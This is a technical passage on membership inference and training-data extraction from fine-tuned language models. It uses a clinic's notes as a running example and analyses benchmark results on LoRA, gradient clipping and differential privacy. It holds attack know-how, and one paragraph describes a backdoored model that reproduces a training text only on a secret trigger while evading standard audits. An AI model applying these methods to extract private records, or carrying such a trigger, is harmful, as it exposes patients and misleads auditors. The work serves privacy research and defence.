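$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[L(\theta_0;x)] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_{\theta_0})$$

The per-token entropy, $H(P)$, is how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss per token from what the base model hasn't yet learned about the text. Only the divergence measures unfamiliarity. Fiction may be hard to predict no matter how many novels a model has trained on, and if so, it produces large gradients even when it is familiar.

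Language also complicates the comparison. Marek and colleagues joined each dataset's texts and cut them into chunks of 256 tokens, so differences in text length can't explain the results. But Pythia's developers built its tokeniser for mostly English text, so it probably splits German words into more pieces. A German chunk would then contain fewer words, and the later pieces of a long word are often easy to predict. This could be one reason German Wikipedia starts with a lower loss than English books.

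In the first table, only Min-K% has a higher AUC on unfamiliar data. It doesn't use the base model as a reference, so it isn't affected when domain learning makes that reference worse. Its higher AUC could mean that unfamiliar texts left larger traces, as expected from the first argument. It could also mean that those datasets vary less in difficulty, which helps any test that ignores difficulty.

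### Results with privacy noise

At ε = 8, the strongest attack's AUC is no longer at its maximum, so its averages of 0.78 on familiar data and 0.73 on unfamiliar data are more informative, but they still combine very different results. With prefix tuning, the AUC was 0.90 on familiar data and 0.63 on unfamiliar data. With only the last layer trained, it was lower on familiar data (0.70) than on unfamiliar data (0.87). The other two methods showed small gaps in the same direction as prefix tuning. Without prefix tuning, the averages are 0.74 for familiar data and 0.76 for unfamiliar data, so the higher overall average on familiar data depends on that one method.

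It also depends on one dataset. SAMSum's average was 0.78, the same as the average for familiar data, and German Wikipedia's was 0.67.

The choice of training settings can matter even more than the dataset. In the main comparison by Marek and colleagues, LoRA at ε = 8 had an AUC of 0.59 on German Wikipedia and 0.74 on GitHub code. They separately report some of the best runs from their search over settings, where the order of the two datasets was reversed. In those runs, the same method at the same ε had an AUC of 0.77 on German Wikipedia and about 0.60 on GitHub code.

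Clipping makes these runs a weak test of the first argument in any case. Without clipping, an example whose gradient is three times as long has an own term nine times as large, because the own term is the squared length. If the software shrinks both gradients to the same length before the update, the loss falls only three times as much on the example whose gradient was originally longer. The clipping limit here was 0.1, low enough that it probably affected most examples.

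There is a more serious problem with the strongest attack. If the guarantee at ε = 0.1 covers one chunk of text, the difference between the true and false positive rates for that chunk can't exceed

$$\frac{e^{0.1}-1}{e^{0.1}+1}\approx 0.05$$

ignoring the small allowance for failure. With a random split, that limits the expected AUC to about 0.525. The measured averages were 0.64 on familiar data and 0.61 on unfamiliar data, and one run on GitHub code reached 0.80. With the base model as the reference, the averages were 0.51, within the limit.

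Unless the training fell short of its stated guarantee, something other than the effect of single chunks must have contributed to the attack's success. Several chunks of one document may have been in the same half of the split, and their combined effect can exceed a limit that applies to each chunk separately. The attack's reference model may also have trained on some of the non-members, in which case its low loss on them would help the attack identify them even if the target model leaked nothing. Either problem would also affect the results at ε = 8, but the limit there is too close to 1 to reveal it.

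The result recurs in most of the models tested, which supports the closeness explanation. Marek and colleagues tested nine models, and at ε = 8 the strongest attack did better on familiar data by 0.02 to 0.10 in seven of them, including all five Pythia models. In the other two, GPT-Neo 1.3B and OLMo 1B, it did slightly better on unfamiliar data. But the models share most of their datasets, so a peculiarity of SAMSum or German Wikipedia could also produce a recurring result. The order of those two datasets also changes between models. On Pythia-410M, German Wikipedia had an AUC of 0.91 and SAMSum 0.76.

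### Fresh text from a familiar source

The two sets of books provide a cleaner comparison because they come from the same collection and differ mainly in whether Pythia had already trained on them. At ε = 8, the strongest attack had an AUC of 0.76 on the books from pretraining and 0.77 on the others. The two sets also leaked similarly throughout training. Marek and colleagues take this as evidence that leakage depends mainly on similarity to the pretraining data and that actual overlap adds little.

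This is probably because pretraining had left very little trace of the particular books. Pythia-1B's starting loss was 2.997 on the books it had trained on and 3.011 on the others, a difference of only 0.014, so fine-tuning had about as much to learn from either set. The comparison therefore doesn't cover texts that the base model already predicts well, such as a famous speech.

Leakage also varies among familiar sources. In a separate test at ε = 8 on parts of the Pile, web pages from Common Crawl, the largest part, leaked most, while Enron emails and European Parliament proceedings leaked least. Research papers leaked more than legal texts, although the two parts are similar in size. Marek and colleagues attribute these differences to the size and diversity of each part. If they are right, diversity may also explain some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

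Another experiment in the benchmark tests the same kind of text within different fine-tuning datasets. In each dataset, 1% of the examples began with a planted string of ten random tokens, and the model later ranked each planted string against 256 new ones. The score, called *exposure*, rises by one each time the rank halves. It would average about 1.44 if the model had learned nothing about the string, and its maximum is about 8. Without privacy noise, the average was 4.67 in familiar datasets and 4.70 in unfamiliar ones, which puts a typical planted string around tenth.

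So closeness to the pretraining data made no difference when the planted text was equally strange in every dataset. Other kinds of planted string gave mixed results. Strings of rare tokens were more exposed in familiar data (4.23, against 3.66 in unfamiliar data), while strings of invisible characters were more exposed in unfamiliar data (5.23, against 3.71 in familiar data). These results should agree better if closeness has a strong general effect on how well a model retains individual details.

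### How many epochs the benchmark used

None of these averages is known to come from a single epoch, because Marek and colleagues don't list the number of epochs behind each result. They searched over ten epoch counts from 1 to 32, along with learning rates and batch sizes, and chose runs that ended with similar held-out losses for each dataset. Matching the losses helps when comparing training methods on one dataset, but it doesn't equalise the number of times examples were presented across datasets.

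The training times suggest that some runs differed considerably. With privacy noise, LoRA took 15.5 minutes on SAMSum and 5 to 6.5 minutes on every other dataset, while the other methods took about the same time on all six datasets.

In the conference version of the paper, Marek and colleagues plot AUC by epoch for SAMSum, German Wikipedia and the held-out books. They trained all weights at ε = 8 and used various pretrained models as references. The graph covers about ten epochs and its AUC axis runs only from 0.49 to 0.54, so any difference after the first epoch was at most a few hundredths. In another graph, for training on familiar data at ε = 8, the loss on held-out text fell by no more than 0.015 but the AUC kept rising, so the model was still learning about individual members after it had almost stopped learning about the domain. Neither graph covers training without noise.

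Orhan's experiment with random word sequences is still the closest evidence for one presentation without noise. The models recognised the sequences, so extreme unfamiliarity doesn't prevent detection. But random words have no domain for the model to learn, and learning the domain is the main obstacle to detection in the second argument.

### Rare texts within a dataset

Which texts in a fine-tuning dataset are exposed depends more on how rare each text is within that dataset than on how far the whole dataset is from the pretraining data.

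Suppose a fraction $q$ of the clinic's notes have some feature, such as an abbreviation or a diagnosis, and that the part of the gradient due to this feature has squared length $s$. If the clinic replaced note $x$ with another of its notes, the substitute would have the feature with probability $q$, so on average it would teach the model $q$ times as much about it. The feature's contribution to the membership signal from one update is therefore

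$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,s\,(1-q)$$

$s$ is higher for details that are unfamiliar to the base model, and $q$ is lower for details that are rare within the dataset. If every note uses "MTX", then $q$ is 1 and the abbreviation adds nothing to the signal, however badly the base model predicts it. A diagnosis found in 1% of notes contributes 99% of its $s$. The shorthand clinic's dataset could therefore be very far from the pretraining data even though most of its notes are safe, while the full-sentence clinic could have a familiar dataset with a few badly exposed patients.

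An AUC averaged over a dataset doesn't show which patients are most exposed. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured each patient's exposure in seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random set of about half the patients. For each record, they compared the models that had trained on it with the models that hadn't, which gave the record its own AUC. A patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data.

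Overall, the attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset a small number of patients were highly exposed, with attack AUCs close to 1 for some. Knolle and colleagues found that even the measure Carlini and colleagues recommend, the overall true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, didn't adequately reveal these patients' exposure.

Some groups were over-represented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected. The models were trained to predict breast density and never received the tumour findings as labels. Images of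 extremely dense breasts, which are also uncommon, appeared more than eight times as often as expected.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. Across all the comparisons, a group's size correlated weakly to moderately with its over-representation. Small groups may also have records that are harder to classify or differ in other ways. Knolle and colleagues warn, for example, that differences in breast density probably affect their comparison of racial groups in the mammography data.

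These models were diagnostic classifiers, not language models, and the study didn't isolate a single epoch. The calculation above doesn't depend on the type of model, so rare notes should also be more exposed in a fine-tuned language model, but no study of this kind has measured by how much. Results for larger models suggest that the clinic shouldn't assume the effect is small. Among skin images, the share with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero in the smallest network to about one in ten in a much larger one. The larger network was pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs, so its fine-tuning data also differed greatly from its pretraining data. But it differed from the smallest network in capacity, design and image size as well, so the increase can't be attributed to the change in data.

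The study also lends some support to one explanation for the impossibly high AUCs at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, some patients' scores exceeded the limit that the privacy guarantee implies for a single record. Knolle and colleagues expected this because many patients contributed several records, and they recommend applying the guarantee to all of a patient's records together.

### A one-epoch test of the two arguments

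A better experiment would vary how familiar the model is with the fine-tuning data while keeping that data the same. Researchers could take two copies of one base model and continue pretraining them for the same number of tokens, one on clinical notes from other hospitals and the other on unrelated text. They would then fine-tune both copies for one epoch on the same set of clinical notes. This would hold language, length and inherent unpredictability constant, all of which differ between German Wikipedia and English books.

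In each fine-tuning run, a coin flip would decide whether to include all of a patient's notes or none of them. The two copies would need the same training method, order of notes, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Repeating the comparison at several learning rates would be worthwhile, because a change of settings reversed the ranking of two datasets in the benchmark. The researchers should train for one epoch and report how far the held-out loss fell. If they trained until the two models had equal losses, one copy might have to be shown more times than the other.

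They would also need to measure the trace separately from the observer's ability to detect it. To measure the trace, they could train many models on different random halves of the patients and calculate how much lower the loss on each note is when the model has trained on it. If this difference is larger for the copy that had never seen clinical notes before fine-tuning, the first argument is right about the size of the trace. They could then attack both copies, first using each copy's own starting model as the reference and then using a model fine-tuned on other notes from the same clinic. If the notes leave larger traces in the copy that had not seen clinical notes before, but the first attack identifies fewer of its training notes, the second argument is right about detection.

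To separate the effect of rarity from that of distance, they could make notes about one condition 1%, 10% or 50% of the dataset, keeping the total number of notes fixed, and compare the exposure of those patients in both copies. This would take little compute with a small model. Marek and colleagues fully fine-tuned Pythia-1B in at most about 20 minutes per run, even with privacy noise, so 100 runs of that length would take about 33 hours on one GPU.

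## How membership signals relate to memorisation and extraction

A membership test helps an observer who already has a note find out whether the clinic trained on it. Patients may worry more about *extraction*, in which someone who doesn't have the note gets its contents out of the model. Either attack can succeed on a text where the other fails, although researchers often treat success at one as a sign that the other would work and use the word *memorisation* for both.

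### Five measures of one note

In an earlier illustration, models fine-tuned on a certain note had an average loss of 1.20 on it and other models averaged 1.27, with a spread of 0.05 in each group. The clinic's own model had a loss of 1.18. Suppose the clinic trained on the note once, and the same figures hold for a 50-token passage that follows an opening the attacker knows.

*Membership inference* works fairly well here. If the note had a 50% chance of being included in the training data, the likelihood ratio of 4.7 from that illustration implies a probability of about 82% that it was a member.

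*Counterfactual memorisation* is the average difference that training on a text makes to some score $h$ of the model's performance on it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\theta_{\text{with } x};\,x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(\theta_{\text{without } x};\,x)\big]$$

In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) require $h$ to lie between 0 and 1, and replace the text with another instead of just removing it. If $h$ is the typical probability of a correct token, the value for this passage is about 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02, which is the membership signal averaged over many training runs.

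*Exposure*, the score that Marek and colleagues used for their planted strings, depends on where the true text's probability ranks among those of its decoys:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Say the passage names a drug, and an auditor makes 255 copies that name other drugs. If the true version ranks fourth of the 256, its exposure is 8 − 2 = 6, out of a maximum of 8. The true version might have ranked that high before training if the drug is the obvious choice for the patient's disease. A randomly generated canary avoids this problem.

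In the usual test of *verbatim extraction*, the attacker gives the model the opening of a training example and takes the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). Only an exact match counts. A loss of 1.18 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.31, so a wrong token would almost certainly be the most probable one at some point in the 50 tokens.

*Probabilistic extraction* gives the attacker $n$ attempts, with the model choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the number needed for an overall chance $p$ is

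$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

Here $q$ is $e^{-50 \times 1.18}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-26}$, so a 90% chance of producing the passage would take about $10^{26}$ attempts. On average, training on the note makes the passage about 33 times as likely, which is enough to recognise the note as training data, but the starting probability is so low that recovering the passage is still impractical.

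### Relative and absolute probability

Membership inference depends on how much more likely training made a text, while extraction depends on how likely the trained model is to generate it. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) illustrates this by comparing the probability of short Enron email fragments under a fine-tuned GPT-2 with an estimate from the original GPT-2. Some fragments had become much more likely but were still very hard to generate, while others were easy to generate but hardly more likely than before fine-tuning.

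A famous speech would probably belong to the second group. If the base model already continues it correctly with probability 0.90, and fine-tuning raises this to 0.92, an attacker will usually extract it on the first attempt, but the small increase is little evidence that the clinic trained on it.

Differential privacy limits the relative change, which also prevents extraction if the secret is hard enough to guess in advance. For the strict form of the guarantee, without the small additive term, Che and colleagues show that an attacker with $m$ guesses succeeds with probability at most $\tau$ (for any $\tau$ up to one half) if the secret's unpredictability, in bits, is at least

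$$\varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2(m/\tau)$$

Min-entropy measures how unpredictable a secret is, and equals 10 bits if the attacker's best single guess has a one in 1,024 chance of being right. With $\varepsilon = 5$, a secret needs at least 13.9 bits to limit the attacker's chance of success with one guess to 1%. A random eight-digit record number has 26.6 bits, well above that requirement. A diagnosis drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones has only about 10 bits, so the guarantee would allow a success rate of up to about 15%.

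Che and colleagues also prove that neither counterfactual memorisation nor extractability limits the other, as long as the memorisation score, such as loss, uses only the probabilities of the text's tokens given the words before them. In one of their constructions, the model reproduces a text when the prompt contains a secret trigger and otherwise shows no sign of having been trained on it. On language models with billions of parameters, they recovered a text word for word from one prompt while the standard audits found nothing. But the construction needs a dishonest trainer who controls the training run, so it isn't evidence about what an honest clinic's model would do.

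### Comparing the two attacks on the same texts

Hayes and colleagues ran both attacks on one of their pretrained models, which had 140 million parameters and was trained for a single pass over about 7 million examples. They took the 1,000 texts that the likelihood-ratio attack scored as most likely to be members, of which 713 were actual members. They then used the first 50 tokens of each text as a prompt and calculated how likely the model was to produce the next 50.

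Extracting even the easiest member would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, which implies a chance of about one in 100,000 per attempt. The model still predicted each token reasonably well, because a typical probability of 0.79 per token falls to about one in 100,000 over 50 tokens. For a 90% chance on the first attempt, the typical probability would have to be 0.998.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a text's vulnerability to membership inference and its vulnerability to extraction, and they conclude that the two attacks capture different signals related to memorisation. The result is good evidence that a high membership score doesn't imply easy extraction. It is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated, because the small model they tested had almost nothing to extract after one epoch of pretraining, so there was almost nothing for the scores to predict.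 They also examined only the texts with the highest membership scores, so the experiment can't show whether extractable texts tend to score highly.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a similar gap for models trained on deduplicated web text. A simple membership test based on loss always scored higher than the extraction rate, and in some cases scored 0.97 when the extraction rate was zero. The two scales aren't equivalent, since guessing scores about 0.5 on a membership test and almost zero on an extraction test, but 0.97 is far better than guessing.

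Larger models can reproduce some texts that appeared only once in pretraining. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, used 1,000 passages of 100 tokens from an extraction benchmark, each with a single exact copy in the Pile. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first half of each passage, generated 20 continuations and kept the most probable one. It matched the rest of the passage exactly in 51% of cases. The rate was 20% for a 125-million-parameter model and 71% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

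The benchmark's creators chose passages that were fairly easy to extract, so these rates don't apply to ordinary text. Near-copies elsewhere in the Pile may also have made them easier to extract. Still, having only one exact copy in the training data didn't protect these passages.

### Using membership scores to predict extraction

Noor and colleagues tested whether an auditor could use membership scores to predict which planted secrets a fine-tuned model would reproduce. They compared the scores of members that were extracted with those of members that were not, to see whether the extracted ones scored higher. Across four models, with and without gradient clipping, loss and exposure each had an AUC of 0.69. The window-voting score of Chen and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.54, although in separate training runs it had detected membership with an AUC above 0.96 on three of the four models.

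This may be because the window score counts how often the fine-tuned model improves on the base model, while loss measures how likely the secret is now, which matters more for extraction. On VaultGemma without clipping, however, the window score predicted extraction better than loss did (AUC 0.66 versus 0.51).

An attacker who has generated several candidate texts must also choose between them. Al Sahili and colleagues compared eleven scores for ranking candidates on the GPT-Neo passages, and using the best one gave only about 0.2 percentage points more correct continuations than using plain likelihood. In a separate test on fine-tuned models, likelihood distinguished correctly extracted phone numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91. An attacker can therefore often tell which outputs to trust without training a reference model.

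### How many presentations recovery takes

*Pandora's White-Box* (2024) measured membership detection and extraction in the same experiment. According to SAFR AI's summary of the paper, *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B and several Pythia models on 1,000 texts from the Pile's validation set. After a single epoch, the ratio of the fine-tuned model's loss to the base model's distinguished members from non-members with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.99. It identified about 95% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. This one-epoch leak is larger than the one Ilić and colleagues found on news articles, perhaps partly because the training run was so short.

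To extract text, the researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations of 50 tokens each and chose one using the same loss ratio. On Llama-7B, the chosen continuation was exactly right for about one text in seven after two epochs, half of the texts after three and nine in ten after four. An attacker would need a copy of the base model and the ability to query the fine-tuned model for text and probabilities, but not the fine-tuned weights.

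The claim that over half of a fine-tuning set was extractable therefore means that an attacker who already had 50 tokens of each text could extract the next 50. Shorter prompts also worked to some extent. SAFR AI reports that by the second epoch, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B, when prompted with only two tokens, gave a probability above 0.1 to the correct 25-token continuation for nearly 30% of the texts. At a probability of 0.1, an attacker has a 90% chance of seeing the continuation within 22 attempts.

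Recognition was thus nearly perfect after one presentation, while recovery took between two and four, much as in Orhan's experiment.

Extraction takes longer because it needs a much larger fall in loss. With a good reference model, a fall of 0.07 per token can be enough to recognise a note. For an even chance of extracting a 50-token passage in one attempt, the loss must fall to 0.014 per token, which means the model predicts every token with near certainty.

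Even with a million attempts, an attacker has an even chance of extracting the same passage only if its loss is about 0.28 per token or lower. Extra attempts help far more with short secrets. If the model starts with no information about an eight-digit record number, it gives each correct digit a probability of 0.10. Raising that to 0.17 would give the attacker an even chance of generating the number within a million attempts, although the attacker would still have to identify it among the wrong ones.

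The number of times a model must see a text before it can reproduce it also varies greatly between experiments. In Noor and colleagues' main experiment, even the most exposed model needed about 15 presentations to reproduce half of the secrets. They used a low learning rate and placed the secrets among more than 80,000 training examples, so each secret had much less influence than a text in a set of 1,000.

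Al Sahili and colleagues found much faster recovery when they fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 emails containing phone numbers. Given the text before a number, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 33.5% of the numbers whose email appeared once in the data, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B reproduced 44.8%. For emails that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

A record that appears only once in the training data is presented to the model again in each further epoch. Office workers also repeat their phone numbers in email signatures, so a number from a single target email could appear in many of the others. The extraction rates aren't compared with rates for phone numbers held back from training, which would show how many numbers the models could complete without training on them. These results are a good reason not to assume that unduplicated records are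 safe, but they don't establish that a single presentation is enough to make a record recoverable.

### Extraction before the best validation score

The usual stopping rules may come too late for a developer who wants to stop training while the model can recognise its examples but not yet reproduce them. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs, on at most 5,000 examples. After each epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 20 exactly.

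The number of examples reproduced rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best validation loss or task score. With ordinary training, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 12% of examples on average and Llama 3 70B reproduced 26%.

An epoch before the model could reproduce an example exactly, its output usually shared more runs of four to six tokens with that example than with others. Slack and Al Moubayed tried stopping fine-tuning when the average overlap passed 20%, which cut verbatim reproduction by more than half but lowered task performance by roughly 7 to 9 points.

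Medical phrases were among those reproduced most often, and Slack and Al Moubayed suggest that this is because their wording is repetitive and templated. Their test would count completing "follow up in two weeks" in a training note as memorisation, even though the model might complete the phrase the same way in a note the clinic kept out of training.

### Memorisation as what records do not share

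Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, avoid counting such phrases by treating memorisation as the part of the model's fit that other records can't explain. They split a dataset at random into two halves, train a model on each with the same settings, and compare the two models on each token of the first half:

$$\text{TRA}_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta) - \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta_{\text{other half}})$$

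In target reference advantage (TRA), whatever a model could learn from either half, such as the clinic's abbreviations, should roughly cancel out. Averaged over all the training tokens, TRA has the same expected value as the gap between test loss and training loss, as does the average membership signal. TRA needs only one extra model, whereas estimates of counterfactual memorisation may need hundreds.

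The researchers used TRA and three other scores to study personal details in student essays, invented job applications, and real clinical cases with made-up patient identifiers added. For the clinical cases, they trained the model to give a diagnosis from the full case, then removed the case and tested how strongly the identifier alone led the model to the right diagnosis. They summarised each score by how well it separated training details from held-out ones. This is a membership test on the sensitive words alone, so a high value doesn't mean an attacker could extract them.

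Memorisation kept rising after the epoch with the best validation loss, and levelled off after roughly ten times as many epochs. For the job applications, where the model trained only on producing the applicant's contact details, memorisation stayed flat until validation loss reached its minimum. For the essays, it rose from the start. Most of an essay is ordinary prose that the model can learn to predict better, so validation loss keeps improving while the model also learns phone numbers that it can only memorise.

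Smaller datasets and higher learning rates both increased memorisation. The learning rate had an effect even between models with the same training loss, so higher rates didn't increase memorisation only by fitting the training data faster. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the best validation loss.

In another test, the model had to predict a number that was determined from the application by an unstated rule. The model learned the rule when it was easy and memorised almost none of the training answers, but when the rule was too hard to find, it could lower its loss only by memorising each applicant's number.

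Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made between 1% and 10% of a 2,000-example dataset depend on a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The rarer these examples were, the more strongly the model memorised them. When the model trained on them alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch, because there was no general pattern to learn. When they were mixed with ordinary applications, the model saw them several more times before validation loss stopped improving. When they made up 1% of the dataset, the model memorised them far more in the mixture than when it trained on them alone.

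A clinic that commits to one epoch in advance avoids the added exposure from repeated passes, because the model trains on each note only once regardless of the validation loss. Its rare notes could still be the most exposed.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also use the measure as a defence by penalising, during training, every token whose TRA exceeds a threshold $c$. If all $L$ tokens of a secret stay within the threshold, the model assigns the secret at most $e^{Lc}$ times the probability that the other model does. For an eight-digit number and a threshold of 0.1, this factor is 2.2. Limiting the relative advantage on every token therefore also limits extraction, provided the other model couldn't produce the secret itself. The penalty makes crossing the threshold less likely but doesn't rule it out. On the essays and clinical cases, it brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained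 model with little loss of performance, though each protected model trained on only half of the data.

### Secrets from before fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can reveal secrets that were not in its fine-tuning data. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2 Medium to associate people with their email addresses, then trained it on unrelated Wikipedia text until it could give only 42 of 100 target addresses. After they fine-tuned it on 50 of its own guesses, without supplying any real addresses, it gave 63. They also applied the same fine-tuning changes to a matching model that had not been trained on the targets. That model gave 13 addresses both before and after, presumably by guessing from the names, so recovery depended on the earlier training. The gains ranged from 6 to 21 addresses across six models, but they shrank sharply when names and addresses were paired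 at random, with no pattern to exploit. They almost disappeared when Li and colleagues had first used a method designed to make the model forget the targets.

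## How the training method changes the leak

A clinic can choose how fine-tuning changes the weights, though it can't undo what its base model learned earlier. The calculation for a single update predicts that training fewer weights should shrink an example's own term, clipping should cap it, and noise should hide it. Leaving a token out of the loss should remove that token's contribution. Experimental results mostly match these predictions, although some methods look safer than they are because the model learned less.

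### Low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W$ independently. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + LR$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $L$ is $m \times r$ and $R$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Let $G$ be the gradient of a note's loss with respect to $W$. Developers normally start $L$ at zero, so the first step changes only $L$. The note's own term for $W$ is then $\lVert GR^\top\rVert^2$ instead of $\lVert G\rVert^2$. If the rows of $R$ are random perpendicular vectors of length 1, this averages $r/n$ of $\lVert G\rVert^2$, or 0.4% here.

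The inner product between the gradients of two different notes shrinks by the same factor on average. In the running illustration, the falls of 0.10 on the training note and 0.03 on a held-back note would both become about 250 times smaller. At first, then, LoRA slows the learning of what notes share about as much as the learning of what is particular to one note. Later in training, a low rank might favour what many notes share, because the gradients for shared content keep pointing in similar directions.

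Ilić and colleagues compared the two methods on XSum, a collection of news articles, using their error-position score. The table gives the share of members they identified at a false positive rate of 1%, with the AUC in brackets.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% (0.993) | 1.5% (0.553) |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% (0.998) | 7.7% (0.835) |
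| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% (0.999) | 17.6% (0.840) |

They conclude that risk depends mainly on the training method, not model size. But under LoRA the larger models leaked much more. On AG News, a set of short news items, Llama-2 with LoRA exposed more members (46.7%) than fully fine-tuned GPT-2 did (39.4%).

A bigger problem with the comparison is that every run used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs (three). Since LoRA learns more slowly at a given learning rate, the LoRA models had probably learned less about the articles in general, as well as about each one. The experiment therefore shows that switching to LoRA and changing nothing else greatly reduces the leak, but not that LoRA leaks less than full fine-tuning when both produce an equally good model.

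### LoRA at equal quality

Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B for longer with LoRA (five epochs) than with full fine-tuning (three epochs). On the six parts of the Pile other than mathematics, the loss test's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.89 after full fine-tuning. After LoRA, it was between 0.53 and 0.60 on five of them and 0.77 on GitHub code, where members and non-members differed anyway. Leakage increased with LoRA rank.

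They say they trained both kinds of model to the same performance. But they also write in their introduction that LoRA "results in significant utility loss", so it isn't clear how close the match was. LoRA also gave much less protection in some of their other tests. On Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on web pages, comparing the model's loss with a reference model's gave an AUC of 0.92 with LoRA and 0.95 with full fine-tuning.

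Marek and colleagues aimed for similar held-out losses across training methods on each dataset. When they trained with LoRA and no privacy noise, their strongest attack had an AUC of 0.86 on the SAMSum dialogues and 1.00 on the other five datasets. So LoRA doesn't prevent near-perfect detection if the model trains for long enough and the attacker has a good reference model.

Their results on GPT-Neo 1.3B suggest that the leak depends heavily on how much the model learns. Without noise, the strongest attack had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.57 against LoRA on all six datasets, compared with 1.00 against full fine-tuning. With privacy noise at ε = 8, the AUC against LoRA rose to between 0.64 and 0.89. Noise can't strengthen a membership signal, so the LoRA model trained without it probably learned less. Marek and colleagues give this explanation for a similar reversal on Pythia-1.4B, where the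 run without noise ended with a higher loss.

The closest comparisons come from their search over training settings for Pythia-1B at ε = 8. They measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. On GitHub code, both methods reached a perplexity of about 4.8, with an AUC of 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. On German Wikipedia, LoRA had an AUC of 0.77 at a perplexity of 14.27, and full fine-tuning had an AUC of 0.82 at a perplexity of 14.60. LoRA seems to leak less at equal quality, but the AUC differences of 0.23 and 0.05 are much smaller than the 0.44 that Ilić and colleagues found on GPT-2. The same comparison without noise, after exactly one epoch, would be useful.

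### Clipping and noise

Differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise $z$ to the sum:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{B} g_k\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_k\rVert}\Big) + z\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise relative to the clipping limit.

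If a note's gradient is longer than $C$, clipping reduces its own term from $\lVert g_x\rVert^2$ to $C\lVert g_x\rVert$. That alone hides little, because a developer can raise the learning rate to compensate. But the noise also changes the loss on the note, by a random amount with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,\sigma C\lVert g_x\rVert$$

Without noise, the clipped update would lower the loss by the same expression with the $\sigma$ removed, so the note's own effect is $1/\sigma$ times as large as the noise. This ratio doesn't depend on the learning rate, batch size or gradient length, so a strange note can no longer stand out by having a very long gradient.

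In the running illustration, training on a different note instead would have taught the model 30% as much about this one, so the membership signal is $0.7/\sigma$ times the noise. With $\sigma = 1$, an observer who tested the model right after the update would have an AUC of about 0.69. If the noise from all 500 updates in the clinic's epoch simply adds up, its spread is about 22 times as large, and the AUC falls to 0.51.

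Noise interferes less with learning what the notes have in common. All eight notes in a batch push the weights in the same direction on shared patterns, and the noise doesn't grow with the number of notes, so larger batches reduce its relative effect further. The model has the most trouble learning what only a few notes contain, which could include how to write about a rare disease.

The next table shows Marek and colleagues' AUCs for Pythia-1B, averaged over their six datasets. The first three result columns are for the strongest attack, which used a reference model fine-tuned on similar data.

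| Training method | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 8, base model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| LoRA | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

At ε = 8, an attacker with only the base model does little better than guessing, but a better reference makes the attack clearly more accurate, so Marek and colleagues recommend a much smaller ε. The figures at ε = 0.1 are less reliable, because several exceed the limit that the guarantee implies for a single chunk of text. Whatever caused that could also affect the ranking of the four methods.

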